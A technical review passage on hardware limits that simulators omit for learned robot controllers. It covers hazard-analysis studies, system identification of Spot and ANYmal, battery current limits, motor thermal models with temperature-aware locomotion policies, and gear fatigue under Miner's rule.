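Several studies have measured how much these methods miss, although none involved a learning robot. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Of all the safety requirements that the students found with any method, STPA found 44 per cent on average, FMEA 33 per cent, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a known accident, 23 per cent. These figures are rough because the students had little experience with safety analysis and worked in only three groups. STPA's lead is also uncertain,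 because Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from STPA and FMEA for a car's collision-avoidance system.

Professionals did better in a study of a British defence project. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing for the same equipment order. They estimated the total number of hazards with a formula that biologists use to count animals:

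N = N₁·N₂ / N₁₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of hazards each contractor found, and N₁₂ is the number both found. By the end of the assessment phase, the contractors had found 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 47. Each contractor had therefore found roughly 85 to 88 per cent of the estimated total. Halfway through, the figure was between 48 and 67 per cent. Some omissions were mundane. One contractor listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse.

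The formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both find the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. This is a serious weakness for unmodelled hardware limits, because two teams that read the same data sheet will probably both miss a limiter that isn't listed there.

Incident records can be used to check a list of failures without a second team. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' FMEAs of antibiotic treatment with 22 reported incidents. Nine were of types that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that an FMEA of lung radiotherapy had missed 13 of 38 incidents. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback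 loops*, analysts used more than 15 months of incident reports to add 16 failure modes to an existing analysis. Hospitals differ from robots, but these results suggest that a designer should expect even a careful list to miss common problems as well as unusual ones, and a new robot has no incident records that could be used to correct the list.

### Measuring the parts that simulators leave out

A listed hazard needs more detail before software can check it as a constraint. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for recording each hazard's triggering conditions and observable signals as well as its severity. For hardware, the numbers needed to define the constraint often have to be measured.

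In a bench test, an engineer mounts a joint on a stand and runs it against a known load while recording current, torque, speed and temperature. Turning the joint slowly and steadily reveals friction, and raising the load step by step shows where the drive starts to intervene. The recordings can also supply data for a thermal model. A bench test can isolate one cause at a time, but a laboratory power supply does not reproduce the voltage drop that occurs when eleven other joints are working.

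System identification uses the assembled robot instead. Engineers send the same commands to the robot and its simulation, then adjust the simulator's parameters until the two behave alike. In *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators*, Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) did this for the arm of an ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The arm gave no accurate torque measurements, so they recorded joint positions while it followed sine waves and racket swings. They then fitted friction, damping and armature (the inertia that the motor's rotor adds to the joint).

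In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot without taking it apart. They estimated eight unknown parameters, two for joint friction and six for the torque and speed limits of the knees. Small errors accumulate and make the real and simulated runs drift apart, so matching them moment by moment would have been difficult. The team instead compared distributions, meaning how often each joint position, joint speed and policy action occurred over a whole run. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least total shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.

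Researchers trained a first policy with default simulation parameters, ran it on Spot through four command sequences, five times each, and logged the data. A search algorithm then tried ten sets of parameters per round for 100 rounds, moving towards those that brought the distributions of simulated and real data closer together. The fitted friction was 0.008 newton-metres at the hips and 0.180 at the knees, which have an additional screw mechanism. With a policy retrained on the fitted values, Spot ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller.

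The team could fit these limits only after running the robot with a preliminary policy. The search adjusted only the parameters the team had selected. Miller and colleagues mention that a model could include how the power supply varies with temperature or charge, but they concentrated on friction and the torque-speed curve. If the battery had weakened during the recordings, the fit could have attributed the effect to the joints.

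### When every joint is within its limit but the battery is not

The fitted knee limits in Miller and colleagues' model allow a torque of 97 newton-metres at speeds up to about 9.5 radians per second, where each knee produces roughly 920 watts of mechanical power. Four knees working at that limit would produce almost 3,700 watts. Whether the battery can supply this depends on the whole robot, so it can't be determined from separate joint limits.

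Ma and colleagues give a formula for the total current:

I_total = Σᵢ (τᵢ/K_m)²/V + Σᵢ τᵢωᵢ/V

Here τᵢ is the torque of motor i, ωᵢ is its speed, V is the supply voltage, and K_m is the motor constant, which relates the torque a motor produces to the heat it loses. The first sum covers power lost as heat in the windings, and the second covers mechanical power, which is negative when a motor is braking.

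Suppose a robot has a 50-volt battery that can supply 40 amperes, and each knee may use up to 80 newton-metres, 15 radians per second and 20 amperes. To jump, all four knees push with 60 newton-metres at 10 radians per second, and K_m is 6 newton-metres per square root of a watt. Each knee then loses (60/6)² = 100 watts as heat and uses 60·10 = 600 watts for motion. The total of 700 watts, or 14 amperes, is within the knee's own limits. But the four knees together need 56 amperes, 16 more than the battery can supply. To stay within 40 amperes at the same speed, each knee would have to reduce its torque to about 44 newton-metres.

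The ANYmal's arm had a limit of this kind, because a fuse restricted its supply to 8 amperes. Ma and colleagues trained the policy with the constraint |I_total| < 8, using N-P3O, a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for constraints. The resulting policy never exceeded the limit on the real robot, even though fast swings brought the arm close to it. A baseline policy trained with soft penalties for excess current instead of the constraint did exceed it. The team used soft penalties for torque and speed limits, where an occasional violation causes no immediate failure but frequent ones can lead to wear. To choose between a constraint and a penalty, somebody had to know what happens when the robot crosses each limit. The constraint also depended on the fitted arm model, since the formula needs realistic torques.

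Spot's software limits the total power of its motors. It adds up the requested mechanical power and heat losses of all the motors and, if the total is too high, reduces the torque of selected motors. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate movements from motion capture, video and animation, then ran them on robots without further training. An earlier simulation model of Spot was good enough for most of the movements, but not for three backflips in a row. The team therefore copied the power-limiting algorithm into the simulator, so that the policy would train with the same torque reductions.

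They also modelled the motors and transmissions more closely. At high currents a motor's magnets saturate, and extra current produces less extra torque. The team represented this as

τ_out = τ_in / (1 + k·|τ_in|)

where k is a constant from the manufacturer's specifications. With an illustrative k of 0.002, a nominal 100 newton-metres becomes about 83. Further terms account for friction and for losses in the transmission, with different efficiencies for driving and braking. The team estimated the efficiencies from torques recorded during energetic movements, including backflips.

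With these additions, Spot performed the continuous backflip on hardware. The flip shows that a policy can learn a movement near a shared power limit if its simulator contains that limit. Because the model gained several improvements at once, the flip does not show how much the power limiter contributed by itself.

Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, modelled voltage sag, the effect behind the jumping humanoid's brownouts, in a simulation of MicroDuck, a two-legged robot 25 centimetres tall with fourteen servo motors:

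V_eff = V_in − α·Σⱼ|Iⱼ|,  Iⱼ = (V_eff − k_t·ωⱼ)/R

V_in is the battery's voltage without load, V_eff is its voltage under load, and α is the voltage drop per ampere. Iⱼ and ωⱼ are the current and speed of joint j, k_t is the torque per ampere, and R is the winding resistance. With 7.4 volts at the motor, a servo can produce 0.963 newton-metres of torque. A single motor stalled at full effort draws about 2.5 amperes and loses only about 3 per cent of that torque. If all fourteen motors draw 1 ampere each, the voltage falls to 6 volts and every joint's peak torque drops by 19 per cent to 0.781 newton-metres, so a leg can weaken because the neck and the other leg are drawing current.

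The model makes optimistic assumptions of its own. It never lets the voltage fall below 6 volts, but without this floor its equations give about 4.9 volts when all fourteen motors push at full effort without turning. The servo's specification lists a maximum torque of 0.60 newton-metres at 6 volts, well below the model's 0.781. Singh and Makhabel ran their experiments in simulation, so they did not test whether the real robot can produce the torque that the policy learned to use.

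### Protective functions inside the drive

Power limiters, overcurrent trips and thermal shutdowns can act without a command from the policy. A useful model of one of these functions has to include its threshold, the delay before it acts, its effect on torque, and how the joint recovers.

The function's behaviour matters especially on legged robots. A fixed arm with brakes can hold still when its motors lose power, but a legged robot without brakes needs motor torque just to stand. If a 35-kilogram robot balances on one bent leg, with the knee 10 centimetres to the side of the vertical line through its centre of mass, the knee has to supply about 34 newton-metres (35·9.81·0.1). If the drive shuts down to save the motor, or an emergency stop cuts the power, the leg folds and the whole robot may hit the ground. Gradually reducing the torque could give the policy time to shift the robot's weight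 or make it crouch, but only if the policy has learned to do so.

Designers can have trouble finding out about these functions. Although Sleiman and colleagues had Boston Dynamics engineers on the team, they published only an outline of Spot's limiter because the details are proprietary. An outside developer would have to ask the manufacturer or trigger the limiter in tests, preferably with the robot hanging from a support. The tests would need to cover different loads, because a limiter that adds up power across all joints responds differently when one knee is loaded than when all four are.

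Sensors have hidden limits too. During Spot's barrel roll, the sensor that measures rotation and acceleration reached the end of its range in mid-air. The policy still completed the roll, but a safety filter that relied on this sensor would have received wrong values when the robot was moving fastest.

### Who supplies the limits of a new robot body

Developers of general-purpose control models want one model to operate many robots, including ones it wasn't trained on. Training on other robots may help the model walk or grasp with a new one, but the model does not learn the new robot's fuse rating that way. The robot's manufacturer or the team that installs the model has to supply the rating, either as an input to the model or in a separate controller that enforces the limit.

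*ZEST* provides indirect evidence of how much work this involves, because it transfers a training method between robots, not a finished model. Sleiman and colleagues used the same formulation for Spot and for two humanoids, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the Unitree G1, but they set the actuator parameters and trained new policies separately for each robot. They also trained some G1 policies without modelling the effect of the linkages through which motors drive the waist and ankles. In simulation, these policies did about as well as those trained with the linkages. On the real robot, they consistently failed at a cartwheel, a table-tennis routine and climbing down from a box, while the others succeeded.

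Even the torque limit of a single joint can depend on how the robot is built. In Atlas's ankle, two motors jointly control pitch and roll, so the available torque changes with the ankle's position. Sleiman and colleagues found that fixed limits considerably underestimated it. An installer who copied such limits from a data sheet would lose usable torque here, and on another mechanism might allow too much. *Physical AI* says safety standards should be assessed on the integrated robot under its operating conditions, because tests of a learned policy provide evidence about only one component.

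## Motor temperature as a fitted model

Designers have modelled heat more thoroughly than any other hardware limit, and overheating often stops robots. Ségas and colleagues report that a stock Unitree Go2 walking at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room shuts down after about two hours with charge left in its battery. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026), Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues report that their Go2-W, which has wheels on its legs, stopped 1.4 kilometres into an outdoor course when a hip motor reached 86 °C. They note that the manufacturer has not disclosed the shutdown threshold, which they estimate from experience to be about 85 °C.

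### How torque becomes heat

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current in its windings. That current heats the copper at a rate of I²R watts, where I is the current and R the resistance. This is called Joule heating, and it means that heat grows with the square of the torque:

P = k·τ²

For the Go2, Ségas and colleagues measured k as 0.494 watts per square newton-metre. A hip motor exerting 10 newton-metres therefore produces about 49 watts of heat, and one exerting 20 produces about 198 watts, even if the joint is not moving.

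Heat rises with the square of torque, so the total depends heavily on how the robot shares its load among its motors. Two motors at 10 newton-metres each produce 99 watts of heat between them, half as much as one motor at 20. The robot also shuts down when any single motor gets too hot, so the total heat can be a poor guide to the risk of a shutdown.

Under the manufacturer's controller, the Go2-W's legs slowly spread outwards as it rolls forward, and the hip motors have to resist. These motors sit inside the body, where they probably cool poorly. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a policy that regularly lifts each foot and brings the leg back in. The mean squared torque fell from 20.5 to 7.8 at the hips and rose from 2.7 to 17.7 at the thighs, while the total rose by 15 per cent. In a test at about 28 °C, the robot shut down after 34 minutes under the manufacturer's controller, when the motor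 temperature reached 84 °C. Under the new policy, the temperature levelled off near 60 °C and the robot ran for 51 minutes without a shutdown, despite the higher total torque.

Matsuzawa and colleagues limited motor heating without a thermal model by penalising uneven torque across the four legs and abrupt changes in the policy's actions. They left temperature out of training because standard simulators do not model heat flow, and because motors heat up over tens of minutes while a training episode lasted 40 seconds. Their solution is incomplete because the robot still needs a second, hotter-running policy for stairs, and people have to mark in advance where the robot should switch.

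### A heat balance for one motor

The simplest thermal model treats a motor as a single lump of metal that gains heat from its windings and loses it to the air:

C·dT/dt = P − g·(T − Tₐ)

T is the motor's temperature and Tₐ the air temperature. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree, and g is the conductance, the heat the motor loses per second for each degree it is above the air temperature. The motor warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it, which happens at the settling temperature, Tₐ + P/g.

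Ségas and colleagues fitted a heat capacity of 421 joules per degree for the Go2's motors. If a change in gait adds 10 watts of heat to one motor, the extra 200 joules over 20 seconds warm it by 200/421, or about half a degree. If the robot keeps up the gait, the motor's settling temperature rises by roughly 20 degrees. In the one-motor equation, this corresponds to a conductance g of about 0.5 watts per degree and a time constant C/g of about 14 minutes, so the motor completes only about 2 per cent of the rise in the first 20 seconds.

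For some robots, one equation per motor is enough. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot version of an animated snowman, whose heavy head rests on small motors in a slim neck under a costume. This kind of model, fitted to 20 minutes of recordings, predicted temperatures in an unseen ten-minute run with an average error of 1.87 °C. The fitted "ambient" temperature was 43.94 °C, hotter than an ordinary room, so it is not the actual air temperature. It presumably also reflects the effects of the costume and the warm motor housing, which the equation leaves out.

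### Twelve motors and a body

The motors in a robot's leg sit close together and heat one another. Ségas and colleagues therefore built a network of 13 nodes, one for each of the Go2's twelve motors and one for its body, including the battery and electronics. Slightly simplified, the equation for motor j is

C·dTⱼ/dt = k·τⱼ²·[1 + α(Tⱼ − 25)] + f·|ωⱼ| + p − gⱼ(v)·(Tⱼ − Tₐ) − Σₖ gⱼₖ·(Tⱼ − Tₖ)

The first three terms are heat sources: Joule heating, friction that grows with joint speed ωⱼ, and the power that the motor's electronics draw when idle. The factor in brackets accounts for the rise in copper's resistance with temperature, which makes the same torque produce about 22 per cent more heat at 80 °C than at 25 °C. The last two terms are heat lost to the air, which depends on walking speed v, and heat exchanged with neighbouring motors and the body. For the calf motors, the full model also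 includes an extra gear stage and assigns 29 per cent of the Joule heat directly to the body.

The fitted values make sense for the robot's layout. The strongest link, at 0.335 watts per degree, joins the thigh and calf motors of the same leg, which sit side by side. A thigh motor 20 degrees hotter than the calf motor therefore passes it 6.7 watts. In still air, a hip motor loses 0.079 watts per degree to its surroundings, compared with 0.180 for a thigh or calf motor, which fits Matsuzawa and colleagues' explanation of why the hips overheat. The body has about 43 times the heat capacity of a motor, so it warms slowly and stays warm long after a walk.

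The model has 22 fitted parameters. Ségas and colleagues compared 1,129 versions of the network and found that accuracy improved up to 22 parameters and then levelled off.

### Keeping the fitted numbers physical

The team fitted the network to two recordings of one robot, each more than four hours long. They designed the recordings to separate the causes of heating. The robot walked at various speeds and stood with its legs pulled apart to load the hips. It also carried 5 kilograms placed off-centre in different directions. Each recording ended with 90 minutes of rest on a stand.

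Temperatures alone cannot determine all the parameters. If every heat source, heat capacity and conductance doubles, the predicted temperatures stay exactly the same. To fix the scale, the team used the electrical power drawn from the battery:

P_battery = P_idle + Σⱼ k·τⱼ²·[1 + α(Tⱼ − 25)] + Σⱼ τⱼ·ωⱼ

The robot drew 43.9 watts at rest, which gives P_idle directly. The team then estimated k from the standing and walking segments. Their estimate of α was consistent with the textbook value for copper, so they used that value. After that, they fit the other 19 parameters to the temperatures.

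Fitting all 22 parameters to temperature alone made the model predict new runs less well and gave several physically wrong values. Idle power was 18 watts instead of 44, and α was less than half the value for copper. Friction was 50 per cent lower than in the electrically anchored fit, and the body's heat loss to the air was 72 per cent lower. Errors like these can cancel out in the recordings used for fitting, but they may not cancel under a different gait or load, and a training algorithm will try many gaits.

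Ségas and colleagues tested the anchored model on 21 other runs, covering about 39 hours. Some used a second robot, learned gaits, or payloads of up to 10 kilograms, and ten ended in thermal shutdown. The root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, averaged below 1 °C, and no run had an error above 1.65 °C for the hottest motor. Nine of the runs had helped the team choose the network's structure. The other twelve are a stricter test because the team scored them only once, with the final model. Their average error was 0.97 °C.

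Research on car motors compares physical and purely data-fitted models more broadly. Several groups have used the same 185 hours of recordings from a 52-kilowatt motor on a test bench. *Thermal Neural Networks* (Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker, 2021) keeps the heat-flow equations and uses small neural networks to estimate the heat sources and conductances. *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration* (Liao, Chen and Zhao, 2025) uses a more abstract model whose internal state is not a set of temperatures, with the built-in assumption that this state is stable and changes smoothly. The table gives some of the results Liao and colleagues collected.

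| Model | Parameters | Root-mean-square error (°C) | Worst error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical heat network | 34 | 1.91 | 7.4 |
| Thermal neural network | 64 | 1.78 | 5.8 |
| Convolutional neural network | 4,916 | 2.10 | 15.5 |
| Recurrent neural network | Over 850,000 | 1.74 | 9.1 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Over 320,000 | 1.31 | 7.0 |
| Liao and colleagues' model | 8,032 | 1.03 | 5.6 |

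For a shutdown threshold, a model's worst error matters more than its typical error, which large networks can keep low. The 64-parameter thermal network has a lower worst error than all three purely data-fitted networks in the table and nearly matches Liao and colleagues' much larger model. The physical network has 34 parameters, but it also relies on a lookup table with 12,810 entries, so the parameter count understates its complexity. The motor was water-cooled, so the exact figures would not carry over to a robot's leg.

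### Why a reward on temperature teaches little

Even with an accurate thermal model, penalising high simulated temperatures can be a weak way to train a policy, because reinforcement learning usually has to link actions to rewards within episodes of a few seconds to a minute, and motors heat up more slowly than that. In the example above, a gait that would eventually make a motor 20 degrees hotter makes it only half a degree hotter in 20 seconds, so it earns almost the same reward as the better gait.

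Penalising the rate of heating gives a faster signal, but that rate depends on the starting temperature as well as the gait, so the policy would get very different penalties for the same behaviour. In the one-motor model, a gait with a settling temperature of 80 °C warms a motor 25 times as fast at 30 °C as at 78 °C, because the motor is 50 degrees below the settling temperature in the first case and 2 degrees below it in the second.

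Ségas and colleagues penalise the predicted settling temperature instead. At that point no temperature is changing, so they set dT/dt to zero at every node. This turns the network into 13 linear equations with 13 unknown temperatures:

A·T_settle = b

The matrix A holds the conductances and the effect of temperature on resistance, while b holds the heat sources and the air temperature. The heat capacities do not appear in the equations because they affect only how quickly the motors reach their settling temperatures. A computer solves the system in microseconds, so the team could solve it at every step for every simulated robot. The inputs are running averages of squared torque and joint speed over about one second, so a change in gait affects the reward almost immediately, although the motor's temperature would take many minutes to respond.

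The penalty focuses on the hottest joints. Each settling temperature becomes a score xⱼ, which is 0 at or below 40 °C, 1 at 80 °C, and rises in a straight line between and beyond. The twelve scores are then combined as

penalty = [ (1/12)·Σⱼ xⱼ²⁰ ]^(1/20)

If one motor would settle at 80 °C and the other eleven at 60 °C, the penalty is 0.88. If a new gait lowers the hot motor to 70 °C but raises the others to 65 °C, the penalty falls to 0.67, even though the average score rises from 0.54 to 0.64. A robot that shuts down as soon as one motor overheats should make this trade.

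In the model, faster walking cools the motors better, so a policy might lower its penalty by walking faster than instructed. The team prevented this by using the commanded speed in the equations instead of the actual speed. They also fixed the air temperature at 30 °C and added the penalty only after the policy had learned to cross stairs and slopes. The policy learned to walk with straighter legs, which reduces the torque at the calves.

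In simulation with a 5-kilogram payload, the hottest motor under an ordinary learned policy would settle at 131 °C on average, well above the shutdown threshold. The thermal penalty lowered this to 72 °C. It also made the policy follow speed commands on stairs slightly less accurately, increasing the error by about 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second.

### Hardware results

Ségas and colleagues then ran both policies on a real Go2 until it overheated or ran out of battery. On flat ground with 5 kilograms on its back, the robot lasted 19 minutes and covered 1.1 kilometres under the ordinary policy. Under the thermal policy, it lasted 174 minutes and covered 10 kilometres before the battery ran out, with its hottest motor still 14 °C below the threshold. On a factory circuit with a steep staircase and a ramp, without a payload, the robot overheated after 25 laps under the ordinary policy but completed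 47 on one battery charge under the thermal policy.

Each result comes from a single run. The ordinary policy ran in the cooler room both times (22 °C against 26 °C on flat ground, and 23 °C against 25 °C on the circuit), so room temperature does not explain the thermal policy's advantage. The size of that advantage is less certain. In simulation, the settling temperatures of separately trained ordinary policies had a standard deviation of 14 °C at this payload, so another training run could have produced an ordinary policy that lasted noticeably longer or shorter.

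The team also trained policies with a strong penalty on squared torque, which requires no thermal model. In simulation with 5 kilograms, the hottest motor under these policies would settle at 80 °C, below the threshold of about 86 °C. The paper gives no hardware result for this method. It might also have avoided a shutdown, but only narrowly, because the thermal policy's hottest motor was heading for a temperature 4.6 °C higher on the real robot than in simulation. The comparison of 19 and 174 minutes therefore shows the benefit of training policies to limit heat in some way, and the simulations suggest that the thermal model adds a further 8 °C of margin.

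### Policies that receive the temperature

Other teams give the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and reward it for keeping to a barrier condition, which Müller and colleagues introduced for the snowman's neck:

dT/dt ≤ γ·(T_max − T)

This is the control barrier function inequality with h = T_max − T, which requires a motor above its temperature limit to cool. Müller and colleagues use it only to calculate a penalty during training, so nothing enforces it on the running robot.

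The team set T_max to 80 °C and chose γ so that at 85 °C, the highest temperature used in the penalty, a motor exerting no torque cools just fast enough to meet the condition. When the robot looked upwards, a policy trained without the penalty heated a neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to prevent damage. With the penalty, the robot repeated the same motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. As the neck warms, the policy lets the head sink towards the horizontal, which reduces the load.

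*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to all twelve motors of a Unitree A1, an older four-legged robot, with a limit of 60 °C. The simulator includes a thermal network of the whole robot. Because temperatures hardly change in a 20-second episode, many simulated robots start with motors already near or above the limit, so the penalty applies from the first step.

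In two outdoor tests, a real A1 walked on flat ground with a 3-kilogram payload. With the policy trained without the temperature reward, a knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes. With the new policy, the robot walked for about 27 minutes, until the battery ran out. The motors started at different temperatures in the two tests. Qian and colleagues also report that the robot adopts a cautious posture even when its motors are cool, which limits its performance on stairs and steep slopes.

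A follow-up from the same university tries to fix this by splitting the job between two networks. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, first trained a walking policy with no thermal reward and then froze it. They trained a second policy, which receives the motor temperatures, to add a correction to each joint command:

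target position = default position + walking action + correction

The reward penalises rising motor temperatures, much more heavily once a motor passes about 50 °C, and also penalises large corrections. The robot should therefore walk almost as it did before when its motors are cool.

The team tested the A1 carrying 3 kilograms on a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs. The walking policy alone overheated a knee motor in about 5 minutes, less than halfway along. With corrections, the robot finished in about 13 minutes and stayed below 50 °C. A single policy trained for both tasks fell while going down stairs. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the single policy had learned to manage heat only on nearly flat ground. When the team tried to train it on difficult terrain, it learned to stand still.

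The outdoor route did not test the robot close to its limit, since the motors never passed 50 °C. In simulations where the motors started at 58 °C, the corrections cut the share of runs that overheated from about 70 per cent to below 10 per cent. But some of this protection came from the robot straying from its path, because turning away from the climb slowed the heating. It strayed in about 70 per cent of runs on stairs and 45 per cent on slopes. This may be acceptable on a wide slope, but on a narrow staircase the robot could fall off the side.

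The running times do not show which of the three 2026 methods is best, because the robots, payloads, routes and temperature limits differed.

### What the designers knew beforehand

Ségas and colleagues' policy never receives a temperature, but the designers had a temperature sensor in every motor and used these as privileged sensors while they built the model. They also knew the approximate shutdown threshold and the physics of heating, and they recorded 48 hours of data in total. Some of the recorded runs ended in shutdown, with no reported damage. The case shows that designers can set a limit in advance when they have all of this, but not how they could find a limit that nobody suspects or model one whose data they could collect only by breaking robots.

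The copper gets hotter than the sensor reading by an amount that depends on the load. *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) studies a humanoid whose motors pull on wires like muscles, with a sensor on each motor's housing. It models the core and the housing as separate lumps. From the paper's figures for one motor type, a steady pull of 200 newtons produces about 12 watts of heat, and the core runs about 14 °C hotter than the housing. At 350 newtons, which the robot's arm reached briefly, the difference would approach 44 °C if the pull continued. A threshold on the sensor reading has to allow for this difference.

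### Hot weather, wind and old motors

Ségas and colleagues based the Go2 model on indoor recordings to exclude wind and direct sun. Several of the model's assumptions can fail outdoors.

Hot weather is the easiest change to predict. If the air is 10 degrees warmer, every settling temperature rises by at least 10 degrees. The thermal policy had a 14 °C margin with a 5-kilogram payload in a 26 °C room, so the margin would disappear in air of about 40 °C, or slightly less because hot copper has more resistance. Sunlight on the robot's body would reduce the margin further. An engineer can put a new air temperature into the Go2 model and recalculate. This would not work with the snowman's model, because its "ambient" value of 43.94 °C is not the air temperature.

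The policy receives no temperature, so it will choose the same gait on a hot day. Ségas and colleagues propose adding a governor that adjusts the commanded speed according to the model's predictions. The policies of Qian and colleagues and of Wan and colleagues are better equipped for hot days because they receive the motor temperatures and were trained with simulated air between 0 and 35 °C. Weather also makes field tests harder to interpret. The Go2-W overheated on its outdoor course in October, at 25 to 27 °C, and completed it six times with the new policy in December, at 7 to 13 °C. Matsuzawa and colleagues' test at 28 °C is therefore better evidence for their policy than the six completed courses.

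Wind is harder to account for, because the Go2 model calculates airflow from the robot's own speed. In the model, the front legs lose 50 per cent more heat to the air when the robot moves at 1 metre per second than when it stands still. A tailwind of the same speed would cancel most of that airflow, so the model would overestimate the cooling.

Settling temperatures also apply only while the robot keeps walking in much the same way. During one December run, the Go2-W's wheels became entangled with another robot's. Its motors kept pushing until it came free, and their temperatures rose sharply. Using the settling temperatures of normal gaits in training does not specifically train a policy to stop pushing when the robot is stuck.

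Ageing changes the motor itself. Kawaharazuka and colleagues applied the same 200-newton load to a new motor and to one that had been in use for more than half a year and no longer turned well. After 90 seconds, the housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C, which is roughly equal to the entire margin of the Go2's thermal policy. Ségas and colleagues tested their model on a second robot, but two robots are too few to show how much motors come to differ as they age.

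Kawaharazuka and colleagues refit the model while the robot runs. Their software predicts the housing temperature over 30-second stretches, compares it with the sensor reading, and adjusts five parameters to reduce the error. Four describe how heat enters and moves through the motor, and the fifth is the surrounding temperature. In a simulated motor whose true parameters differed from the data sheet, the errors settled in about 20 minutes. This is slow for a robot that can overheat in 19 minutes, so the software would need to start from values learned on earlier runs.

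Because the parameters have a physical meaning, a large shift in them can also reveal a fault. In simulation, the software detected a stuck temperature sensor after 400 seconds and a jammed wire after 600. Changes in the weights of a large neural network would be much harder to interpret.

The team used the updated model to limit the force of each motor in the real humanoid. As the estimated core temperatures approached 80 °C, the maximum pull in the arm fell from about 350 to 250 newtons. No sensor measured the cores, so the team could check the estimates only through the housing temperatures. They warn that reducing the force changes the movement of the whole body, which could cause severe problems for a walking robot.

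## Wear and gradual loss of strength

Fatigue is the cracking of a part under repeated loads, each far too small to break it at once. Unlike heat in a motor, fatigue damage remains when the robot rests. How close a part is to breaking depends on every load it has carried, so of two robots with the same pose, temperature and command, one can be much closer to failure than the other.

### Adding up damage with Miner's rule

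The standard way to keep count is Miner's rule:

D = Σᵢ nᵢ / Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of cycles a part has completed at load level i, and Nᵢ is the number it would survive if it carried only that load. The rule predicts failure when the damage D reaches 1. Suppose a gear can survive 1,000,000 normal cycles or 10,000 hard ones. Then 500,000 normal cycles use up half its life, and 5,000 hard cycles, only about 1 per cent of the total, use up the other half.

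Engineers find N by repeatedly loading identical samples to the same stress until they break, then running the test at other stress levels. Plotting stress against cycles to failure gives an S-N curve, which often follows Basquin's law, N = a·S^(−b), where S is the size of the stress cycle and a and b are constants of the material. If b is 5, doubling the stress divides the life by 32. A policy with a low average load can therefore still wear out a gear quickly through occasional jerks.

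Miner's rule fits the constrained Markov decision process well, with the damage each movement adds as the constrained quantity and the total damage the designer accepts as the limit. Training episodes last seconds, so the designer has to convert this limit into a rate. If the gear must last 2,000 hours, it can accumulate at most 0.0005 of damage per hour, which allows 500 normal cycles or 5 hard ones. To check a real robot against the limit, somebody has to have recorded the loads since the gear was new.

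### Where the rule is unreliable

Miner's rule is still by far the most used rule in fatigue design, according to *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019). Huffman and Beckman (2012), in *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life*, say it is popular because it is simple and needs little data, but is well known to be inaccurate. In experiments, parts break at values of D between 0.7 and 2.2. At 0.7, the gear in the example would break after 350,000 normal and 3,500 hard cycles.

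One reason is that the order of the loads affects how long a part lasts but doesn't change the sum. In Huffman and Beckman's own model, a crack grows slowly at first and then faster, and an overload early in a part's life shortens that life more than a late one. The model agreed well with published tests on two steels and an aluminium alloy. *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) reports the opposite effect in a woven composite already damaged by an impact. Samples broke before D reached 1 if they carried the light loads first, and lasted longer than the rule predicts if they carried the heavy loads first, so no single correction covers both materials. If metal gears behave like Huffman and Beckman's model, rough exploration shortens their life most when it happens at the start of training.

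Engineers also often leave small cycles out of the count, although according to some design handbooks these cause damage, especially in welded joints. A walking robot produces a great many small cycles.

Even identical parts under identical loads break at different times. An S-N curve therefore stands for a chosen probability of failure, commonly 1, 50 or 99 per cent, as *Nonlinear analysis of gear fatigue damage under variable load* explains. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, D reaches 1 when that share of parts has failed. If lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with shape parameter m, and p is the curve's failure probability, the share of parts still intact at damage D is

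(1 − p)^(Dᵐ)

With m = 2 and a 50 per cent curve, 16 per cent of parts have broken by the time D reaches 0.5, compared with 0.25 per cent for a 1 per cent curve. A designer who takes N from a data sheet therefore needs to know which curve it came from.

Counting past load cycles gives no warning of scuffing, a form of gear surface damage that can occur after a few cycles under critical conditions. Sonsino (2005) concludes that tests with realistic load sequences are essential because D at failure varies widely, for reasons that are not entirely understood. This is a problem for a learning robot, because its load sequence can change each time somebody retrains the policy.

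### Training a robot to make its tools last

In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) used Miner's rule as a training reward. A simulated robot arm held a plastic tool and either pushed a 2-kilogram cylinder over carpet or pressed down a door handle and pulled the door open.

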